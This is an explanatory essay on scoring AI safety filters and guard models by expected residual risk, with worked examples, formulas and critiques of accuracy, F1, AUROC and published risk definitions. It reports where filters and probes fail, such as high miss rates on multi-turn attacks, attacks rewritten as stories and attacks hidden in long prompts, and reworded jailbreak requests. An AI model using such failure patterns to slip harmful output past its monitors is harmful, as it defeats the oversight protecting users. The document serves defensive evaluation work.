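# Scoring AI safety filters by expected residual risk, and the limits of expected-harm metrics

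## What a safety filter does and how it goes wrong

A safety filter, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a program that reads what people ask a language model, or what the model answers, and blocks text it classifies as harmful. Companies that offer chatbots also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training methods are not robust enough on their own. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes safety filters as becoming a standard layer in deployed systems.

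Filters make mistakes, so some harmful responses reach the user. One way to score a filter is by its expected residual risk, which is the harm in the responses that pass, averaged over everything the system answers, with worse responses counting for more. Most published evaluations use other scores, which measure how well a filter sorts texts but not how much harm remains.

### One exchange, from prompt to answer

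Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a neighbour's locked door. A prompt filter reads the request before the model does and can block it. If the request passes, the model writes a response. Models usually generate responses with some randomness, so the same request may produce a refusal one time and instructions the next. A response filter then reads the response. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) formalizes this second stage: the model draws a response, the response filter, or guard, labels the prompt and response together as safe or unsafe, and the user receives either the response or a fixed refusal.

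A filter should see the prompt and the answer together, because some answers look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic that checks the answer against the prompt while the model is still writing it. People Anthropic invited to break the system found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in an older design that read prompts and answers separately, though the counts are small (2 against 13).

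A detector in the filter gives the text a score between 0 and 1. Designers intend the score to express how likely the text is to be harmful, but a score of 0.2 means a one-in-five chance only if the detector is well calibrated. The filter blocks text that scores above a set threshold and passes the rest, a rule that *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) gives for both commercial moderation services and small classifiers. If the answer about the door scores 0.62, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a threshold of 0.7 lets the user read it.

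Developers choose thresholds in different ways. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) keeps 0.5 for every category of harm. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set the threshold so that the filter flags 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind search for the threshold that minimizes a weighted error, with weights of 50 for wrongly flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for wrongly flagging a harmless question about computer security. The last two methods make explicit how many harmless requests a developer will refuse in order to catch a harmful one, a choice that a default of 0.5 leaves unexamined.

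### The main kinds of filter

Small classifiers read the whole text in one pass and return a score for each label. GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), covers 14 categories of harm this way. Language models used as guards read the text together with a list of hazards and write a verdict. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) calls this the prevailing design. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) show how to recover a score from the relative weight such a model gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe". Probes are small classifiers that read activations, the internal numbers the monitored model already computes, so they need almost no extra computation. Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, according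 to Kramár and colleagues.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, as *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out, and running a full language model on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore use filters in sequence. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a lightweight classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more compute-intensive one, which makes the final decision.

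### Harmful according to whom

To say that a filter made an error, an evaluation must first establish whether the text was harmful. It relies on a judge, either a person or another model, and treats the judge's answer as the truth. That answer depends on the written or unwritten policy the judge follows. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* explains that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input alongside the text, so a developer can change what counts as harmful without retraining the model.

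Studies also use different kinds of judges. For short prompts about hacking, Kramár and colleagues relied on labels from security experts; for attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, they used an automatic rater to check that the answers were harmful. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model list criteria for each dangerous question, and counted a response as harmful if it met at least half as many of them as an unprotected model's answer did. If the threshold were a third instead, more of the responses that got past the same filter might count as harmful.

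### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

With a judge in place, every response falls into one of four cells. The figures below are invented and describe a system that gives 10,000 responses.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all responses that are harmful before filtering, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. A miss is a harmful response that the filter passes, and the miss rate is the share of harmful responses it passes, here 10 of 100, or 10%. A false alarm is a harmless response that the filter blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses it blocks, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. False alarms still make up more than two thirds of the responses this filter blocks, because harmless responses are so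 much more common than harmful ones.

Multiplying the base rate by the miss rate gives the share of all responses that are both harmful and delivered, which here is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. This share is easy to confuse with the miss rate. Kuamr and colleagues, for instance, use "residual risk" to mean the probability that the filter accepts a response given that it is harmful, which is 10% in the table. If the base rate doubled, twice as many harmful responses would reach users, but the miss rate would still be 10%.

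A filter's miss rate varies with the kind of text it screens. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study missed 8.58% of short attack prompts, 26.25% of conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and 42.46% of attacks rewritten as stories. Its false alarm rate varied too. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.71% of short, harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Any overall rate therefore depends on how often each kind of text appears.

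Users notice false alarms and complain about them. *Claude Opus 5*, a review by the commentator thezvi of Anthropic's safety documentation for that model, notes that the model's filters block requests to look for weaknesses in compiled programs even when the purpose is innocent. It also reports that filter triggers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with the new version. Misses are harder to notice. Cunningham and colleagues could measure that their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic because the filter produces that count, but the figure does not show what share of traffic is harmful or anything about what passed. A judge would have to read 9,712 delivered responses to find the ten misses in the table.

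### Expected value

Expected value is the average outcome, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For example, a ticket that has a 1 in 50 chance of paying £100, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of 100 × 1/50 = £2. No single ticket pays £2, but that is the average payout over many tickets. A ticket with a 1 in 500,000 chance of paying £1 million also has an expected value of £2, though most people would see the two tickets as different.

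Expected residual risk is the same arithmetic applied to harm. If every miss in the table counted as one unit of harm, the expected harm would be 10/10,000, or 0.001 units per response.

### What accuracy, F1 and AUROC report

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the filter sorts correctly. In the table it is 9,792 of 10,000, or 97.9%. A filter that blocked nothing would score higher, at 99%, because 9,900 of the 10,000 are harmless. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when most records are harmless, accuracy can stay high even if a filter misses substantial risk.

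Researchers more often report F1, which leaves out the harmless texts that the filter rightly passes. It combines two shares. Precision is the share of blocked texts that really are harmful (90 of 288, or 31%), and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter blocks (90 of 100, or 90%). F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the smaller of the two, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by blocking everything in a test set where harmful texts are rare. In this example, F1 is 46%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, describes F1 as a reliable indicator of whether a guard model's safety judgments are correct. Zaratiana and colleagues rank GLiGuard against larger competitors by average F1 alone (87.7 on prompts, against 89.4 for the best competitor).

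F1 is reasonable for comparing filters on one fixed test set, but it can mislead as a guide to remaining harm because it can be higher when more harmful texts get through. Suppose the filter from the table, with the same 10% miss rate and 2% false-alarm rate, is tested on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless texts. It now misses 500 harmful texts and raises 100 false alarms, and its F1 is 94%. Its F1 was only 46% on the table's mix of texts, where 10 harmful texts got through.

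Two filters can also have the same F1 when one has fewer misses but more false alarms. On the balanced test set, a second filter that missed 100 harmful texts and raised 553 false alarms would have the same F1 of 94%, with a fifth of the misses. A developer who worries about harm would prefer the second filter, and one who worries about annoyed customers would prefer the first, but F1 would not help either of them choose.

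The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, does not depend on the mix of harmful and harmless texts. The curve plots the share of harmful texts caught against the share of harmless texts wrongly blocked as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an expected area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

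AUROC compares one harmful text with one harmless text, so it stays the same as harm becomes rarer, even though a smaller share of flags are then correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violence by released defendants, gives an example with an AUROC of 0.70. When half the people in the group go on to commit violence, about 70% of the tool's "high-risk" flags are correct. That share falls to about 25% when 10% of the group commit violence, and to about 10% when 3% do.

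AUROC also averages over thresholds that no one would use. A chatbot whose filter blocked a third of harmless requests would soon lose its users, yet that part of the curve contributes as much to the area as any other part of equal width. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that overall averages often mask what happens at the very low false-alarm rates where deployed detectors have to work. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports AUROC for ranking and, separately, the error rates that a probe's fixed threshold produces before and after developers update the underlying model.

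All three scores also give every text the same weight, whatever it contains, and changing the test set does not fix this. The ten misses in the table might be ten crude insults, or nine insults and one usable set of instructions for making a nerve agent. Accuracy and F1 would be identical in both cases, and AUROC would be too if the detector scores were the same.

A score that weights errors by their importance partly addresses this problem, but early results from Kramár and colleagues show how combining many errors into one number can hide a large failure. One of their probes missed 87.88% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts. Another missed only 0.4% of them but flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts. The first probe still had the lower overall weighted error, at 3.53% against 5.35%. Whether that ranking is sensible depends on how often such attacks arrive, what damage they do,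 and who sends them. These results raise the question of whether one average can measure how much harm gets past a filter.

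## How expected residual risk is defined and calculated

Expected residual risk is an average over the prompts that might arrive and the responses the model might give. Each response contributes its severity multiplied by the probability that the filter lets it pass, weighted by the probabilities of the prompt and the response. Only one of these four factors, the probability of passing, depends on the filter, so the same filter can get very different scores in two services.

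### From one prompt to an average

The calculation starts with the prompt distribution D(x), which is the share of traffic made up of the prompt x. Suppose 1% of the prompts a service receives ask how to open a neighbour's locked door, and all the others lead to harmless answers.

The model then gives a response, y, with probability P(y | x), which is the response distribution. A judge assigns the response a severity weight s(x, y), which is zero if the response is harmless. The filter lets the response pass with probability a(x, y). For a single text and a fixed threshold that probability is simply 0 or 1. Fractions arise when a guard model's verdict varies from run to run, or when one line of a calculation stands for many differently worded texts, as in this invented example:

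| Response to the lock request | Probability | Severity | Chance of passing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Vague advice | 0.15 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Working instructions | 0.05 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.19 units of harm per lock request. Lock requests are 1% of the traffic, so the expected residual risk is 0.0019 units per response, or 1.9 units per thousand responses. Without the filter it would be 6.5 units per thousand. Vague advice gets through nine times as often as working instructions, yet the two contribute about equally, because the instructions are ten times as severe. In general form:

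R = sum over all x and y of D(x) × P(y | x) × s(x, y) × a(x, y)

Multiplying R by the number of responses per day or per year gives the expected harm for that period. The responses need not be independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses the same components without the severity weights: a prompt distribution, a model that assigns probabilities to responses, and a function h(x, y) that equals 1 for a harmful prompt-response pair and 0 for a safe one. Replacing s with h turns R into the probability that a user receives a harmful response. Most of the paper's filters draw several candidate responses from the model and select one that looks safe, rather than only blocking responses. Selection changes the response distribution, but the formula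 still applies if P(y | x) describes what the user finally receives and the chance of passing is set to 1.

As Dutt and colleagues gave such filters more candidates to choose from, the harmful share fell at first and then levelled off above zero for every model and filter they tried. They used adversarial prompts and identified harmful responses with a keyword rule, so those levels are weak evidence of the harmful share in ordinary traffic. Still, a model that gives some probability to a harmful response, behind a filter that sometimes passes it, has an expected residual risk above zero. The practical task is to estimate the size of that risk.

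### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Papers on filters use "risk" for at least three different probabilities. The first is the miss rate, P(pass given harmful), which was 10% in the previous section's table of 10,000 responses. The second is the share of all responses that are both harmful and delivered, P(harmful and passed), which was 10 of 10,000, or 0.1%. The third is the share of delivered responses that are harmful, P(harmful given passed), which was 10 of 9,712, or 0.103%.

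Expected residual risk applies severity weights to P(harmful and passed), not to P(harmful given passed). The two probabilities are nearly equal in this table because the filter blocks less than 3% of the responses. When a filter blocks a large share of responses, one can rise while the other falls.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) show this happening in an experiment in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They took 100 harmful requests, reworded them to get around a model's refusals, and recorded a Llama model's answers, 27 of which were harmful. They then applied a filter that reads only the prompt, with its threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. The filter blocked 31 of the 73 requests that would have failed anyway but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. Of the 65 requests that passed, 23 led to harmful answers.

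P(harmful and passed) therefore fell from 27% to 23%, while P(harmful given passed) rose from 27% to 35%. The filter prevented four harmful answers, but most of the requests it blocked posed no danger. Anyone who looked only at the harmful share of what passed would wrongly conclude that the filter had made the system more dangerous. Luo and colleagues also conclude that the filter is better than none but wasteful. When they trained a score on whether attacks succeeded and let the same share of requests through, only 6.2% of what passed led to harm.

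The distinction is an old one in selective classification, the study of classifiers that can decline to answer when their confidence is low. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, separate two measures. Both add up the losses from the predictions that the system accepts. Selective risk divides the sum by the number of accepted predictions, and generalized risk divides it by the number of all cases, including the rejected ones:

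generalized risk = (1/N) × sum over all N cases of loss × [1 if accepted, 0 if rejected]

Generalized risk becomes the expected residual risk computed on a sample if we replace the prediction with the model's response, the loss with severity, and acceptance with passing the filter. Traub and colleagues stress that the loss need not be 0 or 1, so severity weights can be used without changing the formula. Unlike selective risk, generalized risk can never increase when one more case is rejected, because the rejection removes a loss from the sum and leaves N unchanged.

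Selective risk is useful for a patient who wants to know how often the system is wrong on the scans it accepts, and Traub and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. A company deciding how many delivered responses to check by hand would likewise want to know what share of them are harmful. Neither figure measures how much harm a whole service lets through. The choice of metric also matters in practice, because the ranking of methods changed substantially on five of six data sets when Traub and colleagues replaced selective risk with generalized risk in a summary over all thresholds.

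### The price of a false alarm

A filter that blocks everything has an expected residual risk of zero. Used alone, then, the score would always favour the most restrictive filter, and it needs a second term for harmless responses that never reach the user:

total cost = R + c × P(harmless and blocked)

Here c is the loss from one false alarm, in the same units as severity. In the table of 10,000 responses, with every miss counting as one unit, the filter's total loss is 10 + 198c. The total is 100 for blocking nothing and 9,900c for blocking everything. The filter has the lowest total if c is between about 0.001 and 0.45. Below that range, blocking everything has the lowest total, and above it, blocking nothing does.

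Those limits are wide, but a developer has to choose a value within them before comparing two reasonable filters. Two developers who agree about every severity may still prefer different filters if one runs a children's homework service and the other runs a tool for security researchers. Each developer can lower the total by moving the filter's threshold, and the best threshold depends on c and on how well calibrated the detector scores are.

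False alarms can rise sharply when the traffic becomes more dangerous. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) reports results for an output filter that screened eight models, with and without web retrieval. Without retrieval, the filter cut harmful answers from 24.6% to 3.6% of attempts and wrongly flagged 7–9% of harmless answers. When the models worked as agents that retrieve web pages, it cut harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% and wrongly flagged 21–25% of harmless ones. Dividing the harmful-answer rate after filtering by the rate before it gives a miss rate of about 15% without retrieval and 11% with it. The filter missed a smaller share of the agents' harmful answers, but more got through because the agents produced many more of them. The false-alarm rate roughly tripled, but the number of harmless answers blocked only about doubled, because the agents gave fewer harmless answers.

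Besides blocking, Kumar and colleagues count lost usefulness and delay as drawbacks of a filter. Some of the language models they tested as guards needed more than eight seconds per text, while several small classifiers took less than a tenth of a second. A developer could add a penalty for delay to the total, just like the penalty for false alarms.

### Two filters with the same score

In the next example, a service gives 1,000,000 responses a day. Without filtering, these cause, on an average day, 1,000 minor harms with a severity of 1, 50 serious harms with a severity of 20, and 0.01 extreme harms (one every 100 days) with a severity of 100,000. Each level contributes 1,000 units of harm a day, for a total of 3,000.

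Filter A catches 95% of the minor harms, 95% of the serious ones and 60% of the extreme ones. Filter B catches 70%, 81% and 99%.

| Kind of harm | Per day | Severity | Pass filter A | Harm with A | Pass filter B | Harm with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Serious | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 | 9.5 | 190 |
| Extreme | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.004 | 400 | 0.0001 | 10 |
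| Total | 1,050.01 | | 52.504 | 500 | 309.5001 | 500 |

Both filters leave 500 units of harm a day, or 0.0005 units per response. But A misses 52.504 of 1,050.01 harmful responses, about 5%, and B misses about 29%. Ranking them by miss rate or recall would put A far ahead, almost entirely because of the minor harms, which make up 95% of the harmful responses but only a third of the harm.

Filters A and B leave the same total expected harm, but extreme responses account for 80% of it under A and 2% under B. The expected value rates the filters as equally good, and whether it should is a question about tail risk. The tie also depends on assigning extreme responses a severity of 100,000. If the severity were 50,000, A would leave 300 units and B 495, so the method used to set it can determine which filter a company buys.

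Counting false alarms also breaks the tie. Suppose A blocks 1,000 harmless responses a day, B blocks 5,000, and each false alarm adds 0.1 units of loss. The total loss is then 600 units a day for A and 1,000 for B.

### Filters in series

Companies often use more than one filter, so that a harmful response reaches the user only if every filter misses it. If one filter misses 10% of harmful responses and another misses 20%, it is tempting to multiply the two and announce a joint miss rate of 2%. The correct rule is:

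P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The 2% figure is correct only if the second filter works as well on harmful texts the first one missed as it does on harmful texts in general. There is usually reason to doubt this, because a text that one filter misses is often unusual, perhaps written in a rare language or as a story, and the same feature may cause the other filter to miss it too.

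Suppose that half of the harmful texts are short attacks and half are attacks rewritten as stories. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues studied missed 8.58% of the short attacks and 42.46% of the stories, which would be about 25.5% of this mix. Suppose also that two different filters with these miss rates run in series, and that their errors are independent within each kind of text. Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts that 6.5% of the harmful texts will pass both filters, but the true figure is 9.4%, the average of 8.58% squared and 42.46% squared. The misses are correlated overall because both filters miss stories more often than short attacks. In general, the joint miss rate is the product of the two miss rates plus the covariance of the misses, which is zero only if a miss by one filter doesn't change the probability of a miss by the other.

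Even if nobody has measured the dependence between two filters' misses, their joint miss rate can still be bounded. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, uses the Fréchet bounds. The joint miss rate is at most the smaller of the two miss rates, and at least their sum minus one, or zero if that is negative. For miss rates of 10% and 20%, it lies between 0 and 10%. At the upper end, every text that the better filter misses also gets past the worse one, so the worse filter adds only false alarms.

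The same bounds apply to filters A and B in series. If their misses were independent within each kind of harm, the pair would leave 15 units of minor harm, 9.5 of serious harm and 4 of extreme harm a day, or 28.5 in total. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 110. Even 110 is a large improvement on 500, because each filter is strong where the other is weak. But a company that claimed 28.5 without testing the pair together could be understating the residual risk by a factor of almost four.

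Srivastava says safeguards can fail together because they share code, data, vendors or credentials. Two detectors that read the same model's internals may also share a weakness. Luo and colleagues derived scores from a model's internals in several ways, and the scores shared a tendency to rank successful attacks below failed ones. Adding a second detector of this type would probably help less than its own miss rate suggests.

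The calculation is different for the staged systems from the previous section, where a lightweight classifier reads every text and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. These systems block a text only if both stages flag it, so a miss by either stage lets it through. If the two stages have miss rates of 10% and 20% when each is run on all traffic, the combined miss rate is between 20% and 30%, and is 28% if the misses are independent. This design saves computation and reduces false alarms, but its miss rate cannot be lower than that of either stage alone.

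### Published definitions compared

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar and colleagues describe residual risk as the probability that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail accepts it, or P(harmful and passed). However, the equation below that description gives only the miss rate. When they compare products, they report a third quantity, weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts, weighting each score by the number of texts of that kind in the test set.

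The weights in weighted F1 therefore depend on how common a label is, not on how bad an error is. In the table of 10,000 responses, the filter has a weighted F1 of 98.4%. As with accuracy, a filter that blocked nothing would score slightly higher, at 98.5%. The paper's test sets have different label proportions, so the effect there may be smaller. Separately, an independent replication would be useful because Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose own guardrail does well in their comparison.

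*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It tests actions whose safety depends on earlier steps. For example, an agent may submit a form to a business partner if the form contains only totals, but not if earlier steps filled it with customers' identities and purchases. The paper defines residual risk as the share of risky runs in which a violation remains after the guard has acted. This share is 85% for Llama Guard 3, a widely used moderation model, and 20% for GuardAgent, which reasons about the whole run.

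This is a miss rate. Every run in the denominator is risky, and every violation counts the same. Cong and colleagues measure false alarms separately, on harmless runs that end in the same action as a risky one. Their design is good for finding which guards can take account of earlier steps. It cannot measure how much harm an office full of such agents would cause, because that depends on how many runs are risky and how much harm each violation does. They also audited an online retailer's marketing agent for four weeks and found a residual risk of 0.61. On their definition, that is a share of the risky runs, not of all the agent's work.

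Cong and colleagues' overall figures also show how much the mix of cases affects a guard's residual risk. Their benchmark contains 30 short runs with easily visible risks, 24 in which the final action reveals the risk, and 100 in which only the earlier steps reveal it. They describe the overall residual risk as weighted by the number of runs, but the published figures for all seven guards fit a mix of 30, 24 and 24. If all 100 runs in the third group were counted, GuardAgent's residual risk would be about 0.30 instead of 0.20.

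R-BED comes closest to the formula at the start of this section. Srivastava writes the expected loss of a system as a product of three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity given failure and harm

For a filter, a failure is a harmful response from the model, and harm follows if the filter lets that response through. The product is then the base rate times the miss rate times the average severity of the harmful responses that get through, which equals R exactly by the rules of probability. Srivastava credits the decomposition to earlier work with Tanmay Sah and restricts it to harms measured on a ratio scale, where a harm scored 20 is twenty times as bad as one scored 1.

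The last factor is the average severity of only the harmful responses that get past the filter, a condition that is easy to overlook. A filter changes this average as well as the number of harmful responses that remain. In the example of filters A and B, the average severity of all harmful responses is 3,000 / 1,050.01, or about 2.9. Using that average for both filters would give 150 units a day for A and 884 for B, when the correct figure for both is 500. The responses that get past A have an average severity of 9.5, because A is worst at catching the extreme ones, and those that get past B have an average of 1.6.

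Srivastava gives an invented example in which the same thing happens. An agent fails in 4% of its sessions, 80% of the failures cause harm, and the average harm is 60 units, so the expected loss is 1.92 units per session. An independent check then cuts the share of failures that cause harm to 1%. The average severity of the remaining harms rises to 70 units because the check stops smaller harms more reliably, but the expected loss falls to 0.028 units per session. All of R-BED's numbers are invented, and the single independent researcher who developed it states that none of its components has been tested empirically. Expected loss equals the product of the three factors by definition, but the lack of testing leaves open whether anyone can estimate them well enough to base a decision on them.

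R-BED's formula counts the full severity of a response even if the user could have found the same information in a library. Srivastava defines an incremental loss, which subtracts the loss that would have occurred without the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) similarly defines residual risk as the increase in the log-odds of a harmful event when a guarded system answers, compared with a system that always declines to answer. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

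Log-odds measure relative change. If answering raises the probability of a disaster from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70. If it raises the probability from one in a million to two in a million, they rise by 0.69. The two increases are almost equal on this scale, but the first adds ten thousand times as much expected harm. The log-odds definition suits a limit on how much a system may add to a risk that exists anyway, but it is a poor measure of the amount of harm.

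The last definition is the hardest to interpret. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a score for agents and robots that they call FRIESA-K:

score = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / K

K measures the strength of the controls. It is the probability of a catastrophe within a set period without the controls, divided by the probability with them. If the controls halve the probability, K is 2 and the score halves.

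For the score to be an expected loss, frequency, reachability and exploitability would have to multiply to the expected number of catastrophes without controls, and severity and amplification to the average loss in each. Dividing by K would then give the expected loss with the controls in place. The formula doesn't guarantee that these conditions hold. For a warehouse robot, Karim and colleagues report a severity of 1.8 million, an amplification of 1.65, a K of 1.527 and a score of 2,563,283, so frequency, reachability and exploitability multiply to about 1.3. Their model of the robot gives a 50.6% probability of catastrophe with the controls in place. Multiplying that probability by severity and amplification gives an expected loss of about 1.5 million, far below the published score.

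Good estimates of each factor can still produce a wrong score if the factors vary together. For example, if the attacks that are easiest to carry out also do the most damage, the average of exploitability times severity is larger than the product of their averages, so the score is too low. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the factors as independent and leave correlation to future work. They also caution that multiplying the strengths of separate controls is only an approximation, for the same reason that miss rates do not simply multiply.

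FRIESA-K is best read as an index for comparing designs within one model. Karim and colleagues state that its scores do not correspond to money or physical damage and are meaningful only when compared with each other. The robot's severity of 1.8 million has no unit, so a score built on it cannot be weighed against the cost of a false alarm.

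## How severity is weighted

Doubling a response's severity weight has the same effect on expected residual risk as doubling the number of such responses. Most severity labels that researchers attach to harmful text don't justify that arithmetic, because they only rank harms.

### Ratio scales and ranked labels

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to their numbers preserve their meaning. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only order, so any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero, and the only change that preserves its meaning is multiplying every value by the same constant.

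Stevens accepts averages on an interval scale, but expected residual risk requires severity to be measured on a ratio scale. Filters let through different numbers of harmful responses, so moving the scale's zero point changes how they compare. Filters A and B in the previous section each left 500 units of harm a day. Adding one unit to the severity of every harmful response would raise A's total to about 553 and B's to about 810, because B lets through about six times as many harmful responses. Multiplying every severity by ten would leave the two filters tied.

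With ordinal severity labels, the ranking of two filters can depend entirely on the number assigned to each label. For example, if filter C passes 12 responses of medium severity, while filter D passes 10 of low severity and 4 of high severity, either filter can rank higher, depending on the numbers chosen for low, medium and high.

| Numbers for low, medium and high | Harm with C | Harm with D |
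|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 24 | 22 |
| 1, 3, 10 | 36 | 50 |

Both sets of weights keep the severity labels in order, but D looks better with 1, 2, 3 and C looks better with 1, 3, 10.

In engineering, combining ranked labels for frequency and severity can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. A US military standard that combines such labels would arguably rate the first leak as a medium risk and the second as a high risk. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

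Some AI benchmarks still average ranked labels. *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, uses GPT-4o to score the harm behind each request from 0 to 10 and suggests average severity as a metric. Minor, reversible harm scores 1 to 3 and lethal or catastrophic harm scores 7 to 10, so a catastrophe counts at most ten times as much as a minor harm.

A practical reason to use ranked labels, according to *AI Harmonics* (2025), is that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss but would probably disagree about how much worse. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, though he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply Stevens's categories ignore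 decades of developments in data analysis. These are reasonable defences of averaging a satisfaction survey, where the steps may be roughly equal, but they are much weaker for a harm scale that covers both insults and nerve agents.

R-BED limits its expected-loss formula to ratio scales, such as money, hours of outage or people affected, and rules out averaging ranked labels. For ranked harms, Srivastava calls for a separate assessment, such as the probability that harm reaches a given level or worse. This avoids false precision, but a chatbot whose misses include both fraud and insults gets no single total.

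Counts by level can sometimes settle a comparison without exact weights. With three levels of severity, the total harm that passes a filter is:

total = n₁ × s₁ + n₂ × (s₂ − s₁) + n₃ × (s₃ − s₂)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the severities of the levels, from lowest to highest, and each n is the number of responses that pass at that level or above. If one filter has a smaller n at every level, it leaves less harm whatever the severities are, as long as they are positive and in order. In the example, C's counts are 12, 12 and 0, and D's are 14, 4 and 4. Neither filter has the smaller count at every level, so choosing between them requires actual values for the severities.

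*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores each answer by its most severe label, which avoids adding ranked labels within an answer. On its scale of 0 to 5, telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5 and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1, so an answer that did both would get a 5. Combining the scores of thousands of answers would still require weighting the severity levels or counting the answers at each level.

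### The chance that someone acts on the answer

A severity weight combines how much damage an answer could do with how likely someone is to act on it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, separate the two:

expected harm = severity × P(execution given the response)

This product can serve as the weight s(x, y) in the formula for expected residual risk. Chen and colleagues assume that execution becomes less probable as its cost rises, where cost covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to rate prompts for severity and cost. Cost runs from 1 (such as writing a threatening message) to 5 (such as developing a biological weapon). On 115 prompts with human labels, the model's cost rating matched the human label 68% of the time and was within one level of it 96% of the time.

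They then measured how often a gpt-oss model complied with harmful requests from the Sorry-Bench benchmark. (The model was the 120-billion-parameter version according to the text, but the 20-billion one according to a caption.) Among requests with a severity of 3, it complied with 6.9% at cost 1, 1.1% at cost 2 and none at cost 5. It therefore refused the requests that are hardest to carry out more reliably than the easy ones. Chen and colleagues call this inverse risk calibration.

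They also found that harmful requests in real conversations are mostly easy to carry out. The average difficulty score was 1.35 in one collection of chats and 1.13 in another, while scores in four common benchmarks were about one and a half times as high. Tuning a filter on those benchmarks may therefore give too little weight to the requests it will receive most often.

Cost is a weak stand-in for likelihood, though. Chen and colleagues don't specify how fast likelihood falls as cost rises, and the rate can change the rankings. Suppose one request has severity 2 and cost 1, and another has severity 5 and cost 3. If the likelihood is 1 at cost 1 and 0.6 at cost 3, the second request has the higher expected harm, at 3 against 2. If the likelihood instead halves with each step in cost, the second request has the lower expected harm, at 1.25 against 2. The severity ratings are also ordinal.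 Level 1 includes misleading individuals, and level 5 includes threats to the whole species, which are surely more than five times as bad.

The ratings also describe the prompt, although the formula uses the likelihood of execution given the response. Good instructions are dangerous partly because they make a task easier to carry out, so working instructions for opening a lock should get a higher likelihood than vague advice on the same request. The severity and cost ratings also overlap. The model is instructed to consider how hard the information is to find elsewhere and how much expertise it takes to use when it rates severity, so multiplying by a likelihood based on cost partly counts the same obstacles twice. Some prompts with a severity of 3 got a cost of 0, a level meant for harmless prompts.

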